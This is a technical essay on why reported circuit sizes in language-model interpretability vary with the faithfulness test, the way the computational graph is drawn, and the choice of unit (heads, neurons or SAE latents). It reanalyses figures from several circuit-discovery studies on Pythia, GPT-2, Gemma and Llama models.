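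Suppose a model's logit difference is 1. Ten nodes each contribute 0.1, a node P contributes +1, and a node Q contributes −1. In the usual test, P alone matches the model exactly with every other node switched off, so the circuit has one node. But an adversary can switch Q back on, which reduces the difference to 0. Switching on random subsets of the other nodes would also expose the problem, since about half of them include Q. To match the model exactly whatever the adversary does, the circuit has to keep all 12 nodes.

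A circuit that passes the adversarial test also passes the usual one, because the adversary can choose to switch off everything outside the circuit. So circuit size under the adversarial test can never be smaller than under the usual one. The commenter adds that the adversarial test removes the need to freeze the normalisation scales, presumably because the adversary can restore the nodes that keep the stream at its usual magnitude.

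*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* applies this idea to the units themselves. It splits the weights of a four-layer language model into pieces and trains them so that any combination of the pieces an input does not need can be wholly or partly removed without harming the output. In announcing the work, the researchers report that the adversary seemed important for identifying which pieces cause the output, and say that this casts doubt on most circuits found by other methods.

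The commenter's proposal addresses a real fault in the usual test and, unlike a shared set of prompts, gives a reason to prefer one size to another. It still leaves some choices open, such as whether to replace a removed node's value with zero or the mean. The adversary also needs limits, because an unrestricted one can break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise on particular inputs. The commenter's team makes it choose one set of nodes for a whole batch of prompts. With smaller batches, the adversary could tailor its choice more closely to each prompt, and circuits would probably have to be larger to pass the test.

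The circuit's size also depends on the choice of unit. P and Q have no combined effect, so if a decomposition merged them into one node, the adversary could switch that node on or off without effect. The circuit would then need 10 nodes instead of 12.

Repeating Drori's pronoun experiment with an adversarial test would show how strong this reply is. If zero and mean ablation still gave circuits of very different sizes, the adversarial test would be another convention, though a stricter one. If the sizes were close, the sceptic would have to concede that weak tests caused much of the original gap and that the pronoun circuit has something like a size of its own.

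## How the way the graph is drawn changes the number of edges

Edge counts would depend on the graph researchers draw before pruning even if everyone agreed on one test. A few drawing decisions determine the number of edges in that graph (the graph total), which a reader can usually calculate from the number of layers and heads.

### Counting every connection

Makou and colleagues report graph totals for five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In these models, the attention heads and the MLP block of each layer run in parallel, so no component feeds another in the same layer.

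Suppose a model has L layers with H heads each. Every layer then has H + 1 components. The graph also has an input node for the token vectors and an output node for the logits. One edge runs straight from the input to the output. The input has an edge to each of the L(H + 1) components, and each component has an edge to the output. Finally, every component feeds every component in the later layers. There are L(L − 1)/2 ways to pick an earlier and a later layer, and each pair of layers has (H + 1)² edges between them. Therefore

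graph total = 1 + 2L(H + 1) + (H + 1)² × L(L − 1)/2

For Pythia-70M, which has 6 layers of 8 heads, the formula gives 1 + 108 + 1,215 = 1,324, the published total. It also reproduces the other four totals.

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Graph total | Total with three inputs per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 6 | 8 | 1,324 | 3,580 |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 12 | 11,467 | 32,347 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 16 | 80,581 | 231,493 |
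| Pythia-1B | 16 | 8 | 10,009 | 27,545 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 16 | 80,581 | 231,493 |

The formula includes neither the number of parameters nor the width of the residual stream. Pythia-1.4B has the same number of edges as Pythia-410M, although its residual stream is twice as wide. Pythia-1B has more than twice as many parameters as Pythia-410M but only an eighth as many edges, because it has fewer layers and heads.

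The last column shows what happens when each head gets separate query, key and value inputs. A connection into a head then becomes three edges. Each layer still has H + 1 places where an edge can start, but it now has 3H + 1 places where one can end, so

graph total = 1 + L(3H + 1) + L(H + 1) + (H + 1)(3H + 1) × L(L − 1)/2

For Pythia-410M, this gives 1 + 1,176 + 408 + 229,908 = 231,493 edges, about 2.9 times the earlier total for the same model. The factor is below 3 because the MLP blocks and the output still have one input each.

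Published work uses both graphs. The totals that Makou and colleagues report are consistent only with a single input per head. Miller and colleagues, who wrote the software library that the Pythia study used, gave each head three inputs. Conmy and colleagues left the heads whole for the IOI circuit on the second page of their paper, which let the search finish in eight minutes on one GPU, but split the heads in other runs. Splitting the heads lets readers see whether an earlier component affects where a head attends or what the head copies. It also increases the edge count whenever a component does both.

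Reporting circuit size as a share of the graph's edges removes some of this dependence. A first-layer head in Pythia-70M has 46 outgoing edges out of 1,324, or 3.5 percent. After the split it has 126 out of 3,580, which is still 3.5 percent. The share of a single edge can change, however. An edge into an MLP block remains one edge while the total nearly triples, so its share falls by almost two thirds. An edge into a head becomes three, so its share depends on how many of the three remain after pruning. A circuit of 3,465 edges in Pythia-410M, all of them into heads, would make up 4.3 percent of the original graph. In the split graph, it would make up 4.5 percent if all three versions of each edge were necessary and 1.5 percent if only one was.

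### Why finer nodes multiply edges faster than nodes

The query, key and value split divides only the receiving end of an edge. If researchers split every node into s parts, and any part of an earlier node can feed any part of a later one, the number of nodes grows by a factor of s and the number of edges by a factor of about s².

The 12 MLP blocks of GPT-2 Small have 66 edges among them, one for each pair. Dividing each block into its 3,072 neurons gives 36,864 nodes. Each of the 66 edges then becomes 3,072² edges, or about 9.4 million, for a total of roughly 623 million.

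A circuit does not have to grow as fast as the graph, because a finer graph also gives the search more to remove. Suppose each node is split into ten parts, and the behaviour needs only one part of each node in the circuit. The finer circuit then has as many nodes and edges as the coarse one, but its share of the model's nodes is ten times smaller and its share of the edges is a hundred times smaller. A very small percentage of edges is therefore less impressive in a fine graph than in a coarse one.

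### A larger circuit with a smaller share

The graph total also affects comparisons between models. Makou and colleagues searched for circuits for a copying task, in which a sequence of unrelated words begins to repeat and the model has to produce the word that followed the first time. For each model, they report the share of edges kept and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the circuit's output probabilities are from the full model's and is 0 when they are identical. Multiplying each share by the graph total gives the approximate number of edges in each circuit.

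| Model | Share of edges kept | Edges kept | KL divergence | Edges kept per component in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 32.9% | 436 | 0.24 | 8.1 |
| Pythia-160M | 12.2% | 1,399 | 0.28 | 9.0 |
| Pythia-410M | 4.3% | 3,465 | 0.29 | 8.5 |
| Pythia-1B | 9.4% | 941 | 0.48 | 6.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.6% | 2,095 | 0.50 | 5.1 |

Pythia-410M's circuit has 3.7 times as many edges as Pythia-1B's, but less than half the share of its graph's edges. Which model copies with the smaller circuit therefore depends on whether size is measured by count or by share. The same reversal appears in the averages over all 15 circuits for each model. Pythia-410M's circuits average 4.4 percent of the edges, or about 3,546, and Pythia-1B's average 9.1 percent, or about 911.

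Of these two circuits, Pythia-410M's also matches its full model much more closely, with a divergence of 0.29 against 0.48, and a closer match usually takes more edges. Relaxing the cutoff for Pythia-410M until the divergences were equal would probably narrow the gap in edges and widen the gap in shares. But two other pairs in the table already have nearly equal divergences, Pythia-160M with Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B with Pythia-1.4B. In both pairs, the model that keeps more edges keeps the smaller share, so unequal divergence can't be the main reason for the reversal.

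Makou and colleagues report that circuits become sparser as models grow, and they attribute Pythia-1B's higher share of edges to its smaller graph. But a circuit's share can fall as models grow even if its number of edges stays the same. A copying circuit of 500 edges would be 38 percent of Pythia-70M's graph, 5 percent of Pythia-1B's and 0.6 percent of Pythia-410M's.

The last column of the table suggests that much of the trend comes from the denominator, the total number of edges in a model's graph. That total grows roughly with the square of the number of components, while the number of edges kept in these circuits grows more nearly in proportion to the number of components. Across the five models, the share of edges kept varies by a factor of 13 and the number kept by a factor of 8, but the number kept per component varies by a factor of less than 2. The three circuits with a divergence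 below 0.3 keep between 8 and 9 edges per component, and the two with higher divergence keep fewer. Five circuits are too few to establish a rule, but they are enough to cast doubt on "larger models have sparser circuits" as a statement about how the models copy.

The graphs for Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B have the same total number of edges, so edge count and share of edges rank their circuits in the same order. The larger model has the smaller circuit, but its divergence is also considerably higher.

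### Counting conventions in software

GPT-2 Small has 12 layers of 12 heads, like Pythia-160M, but each of its MLP blocks also reads the output of the attention heads in the same layer. This adds one edge from each head to the MLP block in its layer, or 144 edges in total. When each head is treated as a single node, the graph has 11,611 edges. With three inputs per head, it has 32,491 edges, which is 144 more than Pythia-160M's 32,347 and matches the total Elimadi reports.

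Conmy and colleagues report a different total for the same graph. One of their figures gives 32,923 edges, which their abstract rounds to 32,000. This is 432 more than the previous total, exactly three for each of the 144 heads. Miller and colleagues explain that the underlying graphs are equivalent, but that ACDC, Conmy and colleagues' search program, lists two kinds of edge that their own library, AutoCircuit, leaves out. ACDC labels these edges "Direct Computation" and "Placeholder". The 432 extra edges are probably links inside the heads, one for each query, key and value input.

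Two smaller models in the ACDC paper fit this explanation. Both have only attention layers, with eight heads per layer. A direct count gives 257 edges for the two-layer model and 1,281 for the four-layer model. Adding three edges per head gives 305 and 1,377, the totals the paper reports.

To avoid the discrepancy, Miller and colleagues compared proportions of edges instead of counts. That works well for large circuits, since the extra edges make up only 1.3 percent of GPT-2 Small's graph, but they can change the proportion more in a small circuit. Suppose a circuit has 50 ordinary edges and enters ten heads through one input each. If ACDC's count includes the ten internal links, the circuit has 60 edges, and its share of the graph's edges rises from 0.15 to 0.18 percent.

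Larger differences arise when researchers translate a circuit found by hand into a list of edges. "Interpretability in the Wild", which introduced the IOI circuit, uses only attention heads as nodes. It treats the MLP blocks as part of the connections between heads, on the grounds that the task consists of moving information between tokens. An edge can therefore stand for everything that the MLP blocks between two heads do to a signal. Treating the blocks this way reduces GPT-2 Small's graph from 11,611 edges to 9,793.

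To compare the IOI circuit with ACDC's results, Conmy and colleagues put the MLP blocks back as nodes and included all their connections to the circuit's 26 heads. Their version has 1,041 edges. Each head has at least 12 connections to MLP blocks, so the circuit's discoverers would have left out at least 312 of those edges.

The circuit for comparing years required a similar judgement. Its discoverers had included every earlier connection to the queries of certain heads in the middle layers. Conmy and colleagues calculated that these connections would make up more than half of the circuit's edges. As a compromise, they kept only the connections from early MLP blocks, which gave a total of 262 edges.

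Conmy and colleagues report both 37 edges and 464 for the circuit that completes Python documentation. The smaller version contains the connections that the circuit's discoverers considered most important. The larger version is described as having all the connections between eight heads, but eight heads can have at most 126 edges, even counting three inputs per head, links inside the heads, and edges from the input and to the output. The larger version must also include edges to heads outside the circuit, much as the MIB benchmark counts every outgoing edge of a node. The eight heads have 344 outgoing edges.

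A software setting can change the number of nodes too. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes CircuitKIT, a library that offers two meanings of "MLP neuron". The default is a neuron in the loose sense, a coordinate of an MLP block's input and output vectors, and the alternative is a neuron in the narrow sense. In GPT-2 Small, the default gives 9,216 units and the alternative gives 36,864. A circuit with 1 percent of the model's "MLP neurons" could therefore have 92 units or 369, depending on the setting.

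### A separate node for each token position

All the totals so far count a component as one node, however many tokens the prompt contains. Makou and colleagues likewise keep or remove each edge at all token positions together. Miller and colleagues also allow for a separate set of edges at each position.

The prompts in the copying task are 21 tokens long, so drawing separate edges for each token position would multiply the number of edges in Pythia-410M's graph by 21, to about 1.69 million. Most of the new edges could not affect the result. The original and altered prompts differ only in the last five tokens, and a token's activations depend only on that token and earlier ones, so the activations at the first 16 positions are the same for both prompts. A search with resample ablation would therefore remove all the edges at those positions, just as it leaves out the edge that carries the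 positional encoding in X-Proportion.

If every one of the 3,465 edges in Pythia-410M's circuit were necessary at all five remaining positions, the circuit would have 17,325 edges, or 1.0 percent of the larger graph. If each were necessary at only one position, the circuit would still have 3,465 edges, or 0.2 percent. Separating positions can therefore make the count up to five times as large while cutting the share by a factor of between 4 and 21. Longer prompts would add more edges to the full graph, even if the extra tokens had nothing to do with the task.

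A graph can also separate edges by the position a head reads from and the position it writes to. Each edge into a head then becomes one edge for each permitted pair of positions. A head can attend only to the current token and earlier ones, so 21 tokens give 21 × 22 / 2 = 231 pairs.

There is good reason to separate positions despite the larger counts. The researchers who discovered the documentation circuit did so and found that one head performs two functions at different places in the prompt. Conmy and colleagues pooled the positions to save time because the prompts were long, so their graph has one node for the head, and ACDC could not distinguish the two functions.

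### One circuit described at three levels

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate circuit for each prompt. Its method, ACC++, starts with the components that directly affect the answer. For each attention head it reaches, it looks for the earlier outputs that made the head attend to a particular token, then repeats the step for the heads that produced those outputs.

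The method also divides each connection into directions. A head's attention score depends on the product of its query and key matrices, which can be split into a sum of simpler matrices. Each of these matches one direction at the attending token with one direction at the token it attends to. In GPT-2 Small, each head has 64 such pairs of directions, known as singular vectors. Franco and colleagues therefore describe the same model at three levels:

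| Level | Possible units in GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 156 |
| Edges | 10,296 |
| Edges combined with a singular vector | 658,944 |

The third total is 64 times the second, not 64² times, because only the receiving head is divided into directions, while the component that feeds it stays whole.

Franco and colleagues use another total for GPT-2 Small, 10,296 edges. They calculate it as 12 × 13 × 11 × 12 / 2, which counts only edges from heads and MLP blocks to heads in later layers. It leaves out the edges that start at the input or end at an MLP block or the output, which are 1,315 of the 11,611 edges in the graph with whole heads. This suits ACC++, which explains attention and, as they acknowledge, does not trace what caused an MLP block to produce its output. But a share of 10,296 edges is not directly comparable with a share of 11,611 or 32,491.

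The finer levels increase the count, but they also show differences between circuits that coarser levels miss. Franco and colleagues traced circuits for IOI prompts with 15 different wordings and both orders of the two names, then grouped the circuits by how many units they shared. The groups matched the wording or the name order more clearly with edges than with nodes, and more clearly still with singular vectors. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits split according to which name comes first. One head that moves the right name to the output appears in both groups, so it counts as the same node in each, but it receives quite different signals. When the right name comes second, several earlier heads mark it as the second item in a pair, and this signal guides the head's attention. When the right name comes first, the head relies on more general cues about sentence structure.

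The node counts for individual circuits also depend on token positions. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, ACC++ circuits average 85 nodes and 154 edges, while circuits from an earlier version of the method average 205 nodes and 639 edges. The model has only 156 heads and MLP blocks, so a circuit could not have 205 nodes if each component counted once. In the circuit diagrams, each head's label includes the token it attends from and the token it attends to, which suggests that a head counts as a separate node for each pair of tokens. Dividing 85 by 156 would therefore not give the share of the model's components that the circuit uses.

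## Attention heads, neurons and learned features compared on the same tasks

Comparisons between studies rarely isolate the effect of the unit, because the model, task and test usually change too. Two 2026 studies come closer to isolating it. Arora and colleagues compare neurons with SAE latents and with MLP output coordinates, keeping the task and test fixed. Li and Subramani apply one procedure to components, neurons and latents. Both studies include Gemma-2-2B but seem to disagree about it. Arora and colleagues find neuron circuits about as small as latent circuits, while Li and Subramani find neuron circuits about ten times larger than latent circuits. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in the rules for choosing nodes.

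### Inside the MLP block or at its output

The belief that neuron circuits are large comes in large part from Marks and colleagues' work on subject-verb agreement, where about 1,500 "neurons" explained only half of Pythia-70M's performance. They used the term "neurons" loosely and did not include the hidden activations inside the MLP blocks.

Arora and colleagues repeated the comparison in Llama 3.1 8B with the same four types of sentence. For each type, they scored the nodes on 300 pairs of sentences whose subjects differ in number, such as "The parents" and "The parent". They kept the k nodes with the highest scores, mean-ablated the others and measured faithfulness on 40 new pairs. They also measured completeness, which uses the same formula but ablates the circuit and leaves everything else intact, so a perfect circuit scores 0.

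Circuits made of MLP neurons in the narrow sense were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP output coordinates. Arora and colleagues found roughly the same ratio in Gemma-2-2B.

Suppose one neuron determines whether the verb is singular, and it writes the vector (1, −1, 1, −1) to a stream with four coordinates. A circuit of neurons needs only that neuron, but a circuit of output coordinates needs all four coordinates. In Llama 3.1 8B, a neuron can spread its output over 4,096 coordinates. Arora and colleagues suggest that concepts tend to line up with neurons because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. Nothing comparable happens to the output coordinates. The attribution scores fit this account, since neurons had more extreme scores than output coordinates, and a few very high scores make a small circuit possible.

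The neuron circuits are smaller even though there are more neurons to choose from. Each MLP block in this model has 14,336 neurons and 4,096 output coordinates, so a hundredfold difference in the number of units kept is a 350-fold difference in the fraction kept.

This result undermines the older comparison between neurons and latents. Marks and colleagues needed 50,000 "neurons" in Gemma-2-2B. Dividing that by 100 gives 500, about the size of their SAE circuit. The match is partly luck, since the two figures are for different levels of performance and the 50,000 include attention outputs and the residual stream. But it suggests that the choice of coordinates could account for most of the gap in circuit size.

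The loose definition also affects comparisons at equal counts. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which all the professors were men and all the nurses women, so it learned to rely on gender. They then removed the 55 SAE latents that contributed most to the gender signal by setting them to zero. In a separate test, they removed 55 neurons, again in the loose sense, by setting them to their means rather than zero. On biographies with both genders in both professions, accuracy rose from 61.9 percent to 88.5 percent without the latents, but only to 75.5 percent without the neurons. The test shows that 55 latents can matter more than 55 coordinates, but not how removing 55 MLP neurons would have affected accuracy.

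Anyone who keeps the default setting in *CircuitKIT* (2026), which scores output coordinates partly because they take less compute, should expect much larger circuits.

### A better attribution score

Arora and colleagues first ranked the nodes with integrated gradients, which took ten backward passes, and found that neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than latent circuits. The remaining gap closed when they switched to relevance patching (RelP), which needs only one backward pass.

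RelP multiplies the change in a node's activation by a gradient, as other methods do, but it computes the gradient through a stand-in for the model. The stand-in gives the same outputs but treats some quantities as constants, including the attention patterns, the scales in layer normalisation, and the factor σ(x), which lies between 0 and 1, in the activation function x × σ(x). At x = −1.28, this function has a value of −0.28 but a slope of 0, so an ordinary gradient attributes none of the output to the input. RelP holds σ(x) at 0.22, which makes the slope 0.22, and multiplying that slope by −1.28 gives the output of −0.28.

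Gated MLP blocks need another correction. If a neuron's activation is 2 × 3 = 6, multiplying each factor by its gradient gives 6 for each, or 12 in total. RelP halves both gradients, so the contributions add up to 6.

With RelP, a circuit of about 200 neurons reached near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. Arora and colleagues tested the circuits on the original model, so the stand-in affected only the ranking. RelP helped latents less than neurons. It slightly improved circuits for SAEs trained on MLP outputs but did not improve those for SAEs trained on the residual stream. Some of the earlier difference in circuit size therefore arose because integrated gradients ranked some kinds of unit better than others.

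On the MIB benchmark, where the nodes are whole components, RelP had an average CMD of 0.08 on Llama 3.1, the same as plain EAP. A better attribution method may therefore matter more when the units are small, though the two benchmarks differ in too many other ways to be sure.

Arora and colleagues also scored nodes without paired sentences, and neurons were still the best of the unlearned units under both mean and zero ablation. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many transcoder latents each line up with a single neuron, which is one reason why circuits of neurons and circuits of learned features could be similar in size.

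### What the 200 neurons leave out

The graph counts the same neuron separately at each token position, so the figure of 200 probably overstates the number of distinct neurons. For example, one neuron in layer 19 accounts for three of the nodes in a 500-node circuit for sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars".

The count of 200 neurons also excludes attention heads. To choose between "has" and "have" after "cars", the model needs the information that "secretaries" is plural, and attention heads carry that information to the later position. The test ablates only neurons and leaves the heads intact, so the heads are not counted. The faithfulness formula then subtracts the model's performance with every neuron ablated and every head intact. The 200 neurons therefore explain nearly all of what the MLP blocks add on this task, but a complete circuit would also include the heads.

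The same kind of circuit is large when measured in edges. Arora and colleagues pruned the roughly 500,000 possible edges among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, and needed about 100,000 of them to reach a faithfulness of just over 0.8. They describe this as 10 percent of the candidates, although 100,000 is 20 percent of 500,000. Either way, working out how the neurons interact would mean examining tens of thousands of edges.

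Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete neuron circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found 257 neurons that passed their threshold, after excluding 12 neurons from all their circuits by hand. They then chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's answer for five of the six groups, which supports the labels. The 23 neurons were selected for readers, much like the drawn circuits of Gao and colleagues, so 257 is the number to compare with other counts.

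### One procedure for components and neurons

Li and Subramani ask whether a task's circuit stays the same from prompt to prompt and whether it differs from other tasks' circuits. They use six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and easy and hard science exam questions. Their five models have between 2 and 4 billion parameters and come from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families.

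For each of 1,000 prompts per task, the method scores every node and keeps the top K percent as that prompt's circuit. A consensus rule then builds the task's circuit from the nodes that appear in at least P percent of the prompts' circuits. The main results use K = 10 and P = 50.

Because K is fixed in advance, a single prompt's circuit is the same size for every task. In Gemma-2-2B, it has 24 components or 23,962 neurons. Only the consensus circuit can vary in size, depending on how much the prompts' circuits overlap. It has about 170 neurons for hard science questions and about 6,900 for naming a colour. The science circuit is smaller because the questions differ more from one another, so fewer neurons appear in half of their circuits. Answering a science question probably doesn't use fewer neurons than copying a colour.

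Li and Subramani use three measures:

reuse = average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the consensus circuit

necessity = (accuracy with a random control ablated − accuracy with the circuit ablated) / normal accuracy

specificity gap = accuracy lost on a task when its own circuit is ablated − average loss when the circuits of the other five tasks are ablated

The control has the same number of nodes as the circuit and the same mix of heads and MLP blocks, but comes from outside the circuit. If a model normally gets 80 percent of the answers right, 70 percent with the control ablated and 30 percent with the circuit ablated, the necessity is (70 − 30) / 80 = 0.5.

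| Measure, at K = 10 and P = 50 | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Mean specificity gap, in percentage points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Component circuits are consistent across prompts but hardly specific to a task, while neuron circuits are task-specific but vary from prompt to prompt. Li and Subramani found the same pattern when they repeated the experiments with mean ablation instead of zero ablation.

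Much of the result for components follows from the choice of K. Under EAP-IG, a typical circuit of 24 components in Gemma-2-2B contains about 22 of the model's 26 MLP blocks. Any two sets of 22 blocks out of 26 share at least 18, so high reuse and overlap between tasks are unavoidable. The circuits for Boolean logic and IOI are identical in this model. Zeroing more than 20 of the 26 blocks would damage almost any ability, so it can hardly show that a circuit is specific to one task. Llama-3.2-3B has 700 components, but its addition circuits still contain all 28 MLP blocks, along with 42 heads.

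If 22 of Gemma's 26 blocks are in the circuit, only four remain for the control used to measure necessity, so the control can't match the circuit's mix of heads and blocks. A control with fewer blocks would probably do less damage, which would make the circuit seem more necessary. Neuron circuits don't have this problem because they contain about 1 percent of the neurons, leaving plenty for the control. The necessity scores of the two kinds of circuit are therefore not directly comparable.

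When K is reduced to 1, however, the component circuit for addition is specific in most of the models. Switching the attribution method to RelP, which selects more heads, also raises the specificity gap for components to about 13 points in both Gemma models. Li and Subramani conclude that components are too coarse to isolate what is special about a task. I think their results support a narrower claim, that circuits containing most of a model's MLP blocks are too coarse.

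They also compared circuits by their overlap, the number of nodes two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. For one task, the component circuits from EAP-IG and RelP had an average overlap of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for the EAP-IG circuits of two different tasks. Changing the attribution method altered a component circuit more than changing the task did, even though K fixed the number of nodes chosen for each prompt.

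### Raising the consensus threshold

Tightening the consensus rule shrinks neuron circuits much more than component circuits. When P, the share of prompts' circuits in which a node must appear, rises from 50 to 100 percent, component circuits under EAP-IG shrink by a factor of about three. Neuron circuits shrink by a factor of 5 to 10 when P rises from 50 to just 75 percent, and they are nearly empty at 100 percent.

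Suppose an MLP block has 100 neurons, and each of ten kinds of prompt relies on a different ten of them. The block belongs to every prompt's circuit, so the component count is 1 at any value of P. Each neuron belongs to a tenth of the circuits, so the neuron count is 0 at any P above 10 percent. A consensus circuit cannot show that the model uses ten neurons on every prompt.

On IOI, the rule can remove the units that do the task. In Gemma-2-2B, 256 SAE latents appeared in at least half of the prompts' circuits, but ablating all of them left accuracy at 100 percent. When Li and Subramani instead ablated each prompt's own top latents, the log-probability of the right name fell by 12 to 20, making it at least 160,000 times less likely. They conclude that the shared latents encode the sentence template, while the latents that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. Reporting the 256 shared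 latents as the IOI circuit would therefore omit the ones that select the name.

The published reuse figures for neurons are probably too high. In Gemma-2-2B, the published mean over the six tasks is 9.4 percent, or about 2,250 of the 23,962 neurons in a prompt's circuit. But the consensus circuits contain only 2,242 neurons on average. For both figures to be right, practically every consensus neuron would have to appear in every prompt's circuit, and raising P would then hardly shrink the consensus circuits. The published figure seems to be the ratio of the two circuit sizes, since 2,242 divided by 23,962 is 9.4 percent.

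If so, true reuse at P = 50 is between half and all of the published figure, because each consensus node appears in at least half of the prompts' circuits. The same correction would put the median for components under EAP-IG between 44 and 89 percent, still far above the figure for neurons.

### 226 latents against 2,242 neurons

Li and Subramani extended the procedure to SAE latents in Gemma-2-2B. The latent circuits were roughly a tenth the size of the neuron circuits but about as necessary and about as specific, with gaps of 28.3 and 29.7 percent of normal accuracy.

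The rule for choosing nodes took the top 10 percent of all neurons in the model, but for latents it took the top 10 percent of only those with a nonzero score on the prompt. A latent gets a nonzero score only if its activation differs between the original and the altered prompt, and most latents are inactive on both.

| Step | Neurons | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|
| Units in the model | 239,616 | 425,984 |
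| Units from which the top 10 percent comes | 239,616 | 10,700 to 31,100 |
| Units in one prompt's circuit | 23,962 | 1,070 to 3,110 |
| Units in the average consensus circuit | 2,242 | 226 |

Before the consensus rule is applied, each prompt's neuron circuit is therefore 8 to 22 times as large as its latent circuit. For neurons, the consensus circuit is 9.4 percent of the size of a prompt's circuit. If the same percentage held for latents, the consensus circuits would have 100 to 290 latents, a range that includes the observed 226. The selection rule alone can produce a tenfold gap.

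Li and Subramani had a good reason for the rule. Ten percent of all latents would be about 42,600, more than the number with a nonzero score on any prompt, so the circuit would have to include latents that score zero. But the rule makes the size comparison nearly circular, because the latent circuits start out about ten times smaller.

The damage from ablation is better evidence that latent circuits are compact, since removing 226 latents hurts the tasks about as much as removing 2,242 neurons. However, Li and Subramani compare the two units at equal K, not at equal size, so they don't show how much damage removing the best 226 neurons would do. A much fairer test would compare the damage from removing the 226 latents with the damage from removing the neuron circuits at K = 1, which average about 300 neurons for this model.

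Arora and colleagues compared the units at equal performance by plotting faithfulness and completeness against the number of nodes. In this comparison, neurons were competitive with latents in Gemma-2-2B. The two studies use different tasks, and Li and Subramani test what happens without the circuit, while Arora and colleagues also test what the circuit can do alone. Even so, the equal-performance comparison is the better guide to size, because its node counts depend on the task rather than on a percentage the researchers chose beforehand.

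### Error nodes

Comparisons with latents must account for what the SAEs fail to reconstruct, and the three studies do this differently. Marks and colleagues include error nodes in their circuits, but also tested the circuits without them. Removing the residual stream errors severely disrupted the model and lowered its best possible performance. Removing only the errors from attention and MLP outputs did less harm. So at least some of the performance of an SAE circuit with fewer than 100 nodes comes from error nodes, which nobody can interpret.

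Arora and colleagues include an error node in a circuit when its score passes the threshold. In Llama 3.1 8B, an error node is a vector of 4,096 numbers, so counting it as one node favours latents over neurons, whose circuits have no error nodes. This makes it more impressive that neurons matched latents.

Li and Subramani hold the errors fixed and do not count them. Removing latents therefore never removes the information in the errors, which probably makes latent circuits seem less necessary than they are. The 226 latents are also only part of the prompt's representation, because the count leaves out the errors.

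*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, an interim report on a project from the MATS research programme, points out that a worse SAE can yield a smaller circuit when error nodes are included. Suppose a behaviour depends on ten directions in the residual stream. A good SAE has a latent for each, so the circuit has ten nodes. A worse SAE has latents for only four, and the other six directions end up in the error node. The circuit then has five nodes instead of ten, at the same faithfulness. Reporting faithfulness with and without the error nodes, as Marks and colleagues do, would show the difference.

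### Dictionary width and feature splitting

Researchers also choose how many latents an SAE has. In a larger SAE, one general latent often splits into several specific ones. A latent for colour words might become separate latents for red, blue and green. In a related problem called feature absorption, a general latent fails to activate in some cases where it should, and a more specific latent activates instead.

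Splitting a latent can make a circuit larger or smaller, depending on how researchers combine the prompts. Suppose a latent for colour words splits into ten, and each prompt mentions one colour, so each prompt's own circuit still contains one colour latent. Arora and colleagues average the scores over all prompts, so a circuit that works on every prompt would need all ten latents instead of one. Under the consensus rule with P = 50, the circuit would contain no colour latents, because none of the ten appears in enough prompts to be included.

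The available tests suggest that a fourfold increase in SAE width has little effect. In Gemma-2-2B, Arora and colleagues found that SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents gave circuits of similar size. Li and Subramani tried the wider SAEs on three tasks, testing reuse and necessity but not the number of latents in the circuit. Reuse stayed the same on IOI and the colour question and fell slightly on addition. Much wider SAEs might behave differently.

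### Layers without a dictionary

The smallest latent circuits come from models with very few SAEs. The Gemma 9B project placed only four on the residual stream, about ten layers apart. It used no error nodes, trained a mask for the latents at each token position, and replaced the removed latents with their means. One of its circuits reached 95 percent faithfulness with fewer than 20 latents.

The count covers only what passes through those four points. About ten layers of heads and MLP blocks run in full between one SAE and the next, and the circuit includes none of their computation. The researchers state that their circuits show which representations the model needs, not how or when it computes something. They justify the method by arguing that later layers can get information from earlier ones only through the residual stream, so the latents at each point include everything the rest of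 the model depends on.

A commenter objected that skipping layers seems unprincipled and imagined a single SAE on the final layer. Its latents could reproduce the model's behaviour almost perfectly but would give practically no insight into how the model arrived at them. For subject-verb agreement, such a circuit might need only a latent for predicting a plural verb, so it would be tiny and highly faithful.

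A concept that merely persists across layers counts again at each SAE, so the number of SAEs also affects circuit size. In the Gemma 9B project, IOI circuits were found to need many latents for this reason. With four SAEs, a name that the model carries from the start of the network to the end counts four times. With an SAE after every layer, as in Li and Subramani's study, it could count up to 26 times. Neuron circuits don't have this repetition, because a neuron writes to the residual stream once and the stream carries the result forward.

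Li and Subramani's 226 latents average about 9 per layer. At that rate, a circuit found with four SAEs would have about 35 latents, which is not far from the Gemma 9B figure. This is only a rough check because the models, tasks and search methods differ, but it suggests that much of the difference between 226 and fewer than 20 could come from how many layers have a dictionary.

A circuit of this kind can still be useful. In one of the project's tasks, the model had to predict what Python prints when a program looks up a name in a table of ages. If the name isn't a key in the table, the right answer is an error message. From the circuit, the researchers suspected that the model relies only on whether the name occurs twice in the prompt. They tested this by swapping the keys and values, so that the name was still in the table but no longer a key. The full model gave a 66 percent probability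 to the first digit of an age and only 8 percent to the error message. The latents correctly showed what the model relies on, but not which heads or neurons detect the repeated name.

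## How the pruning cutoff sets the count

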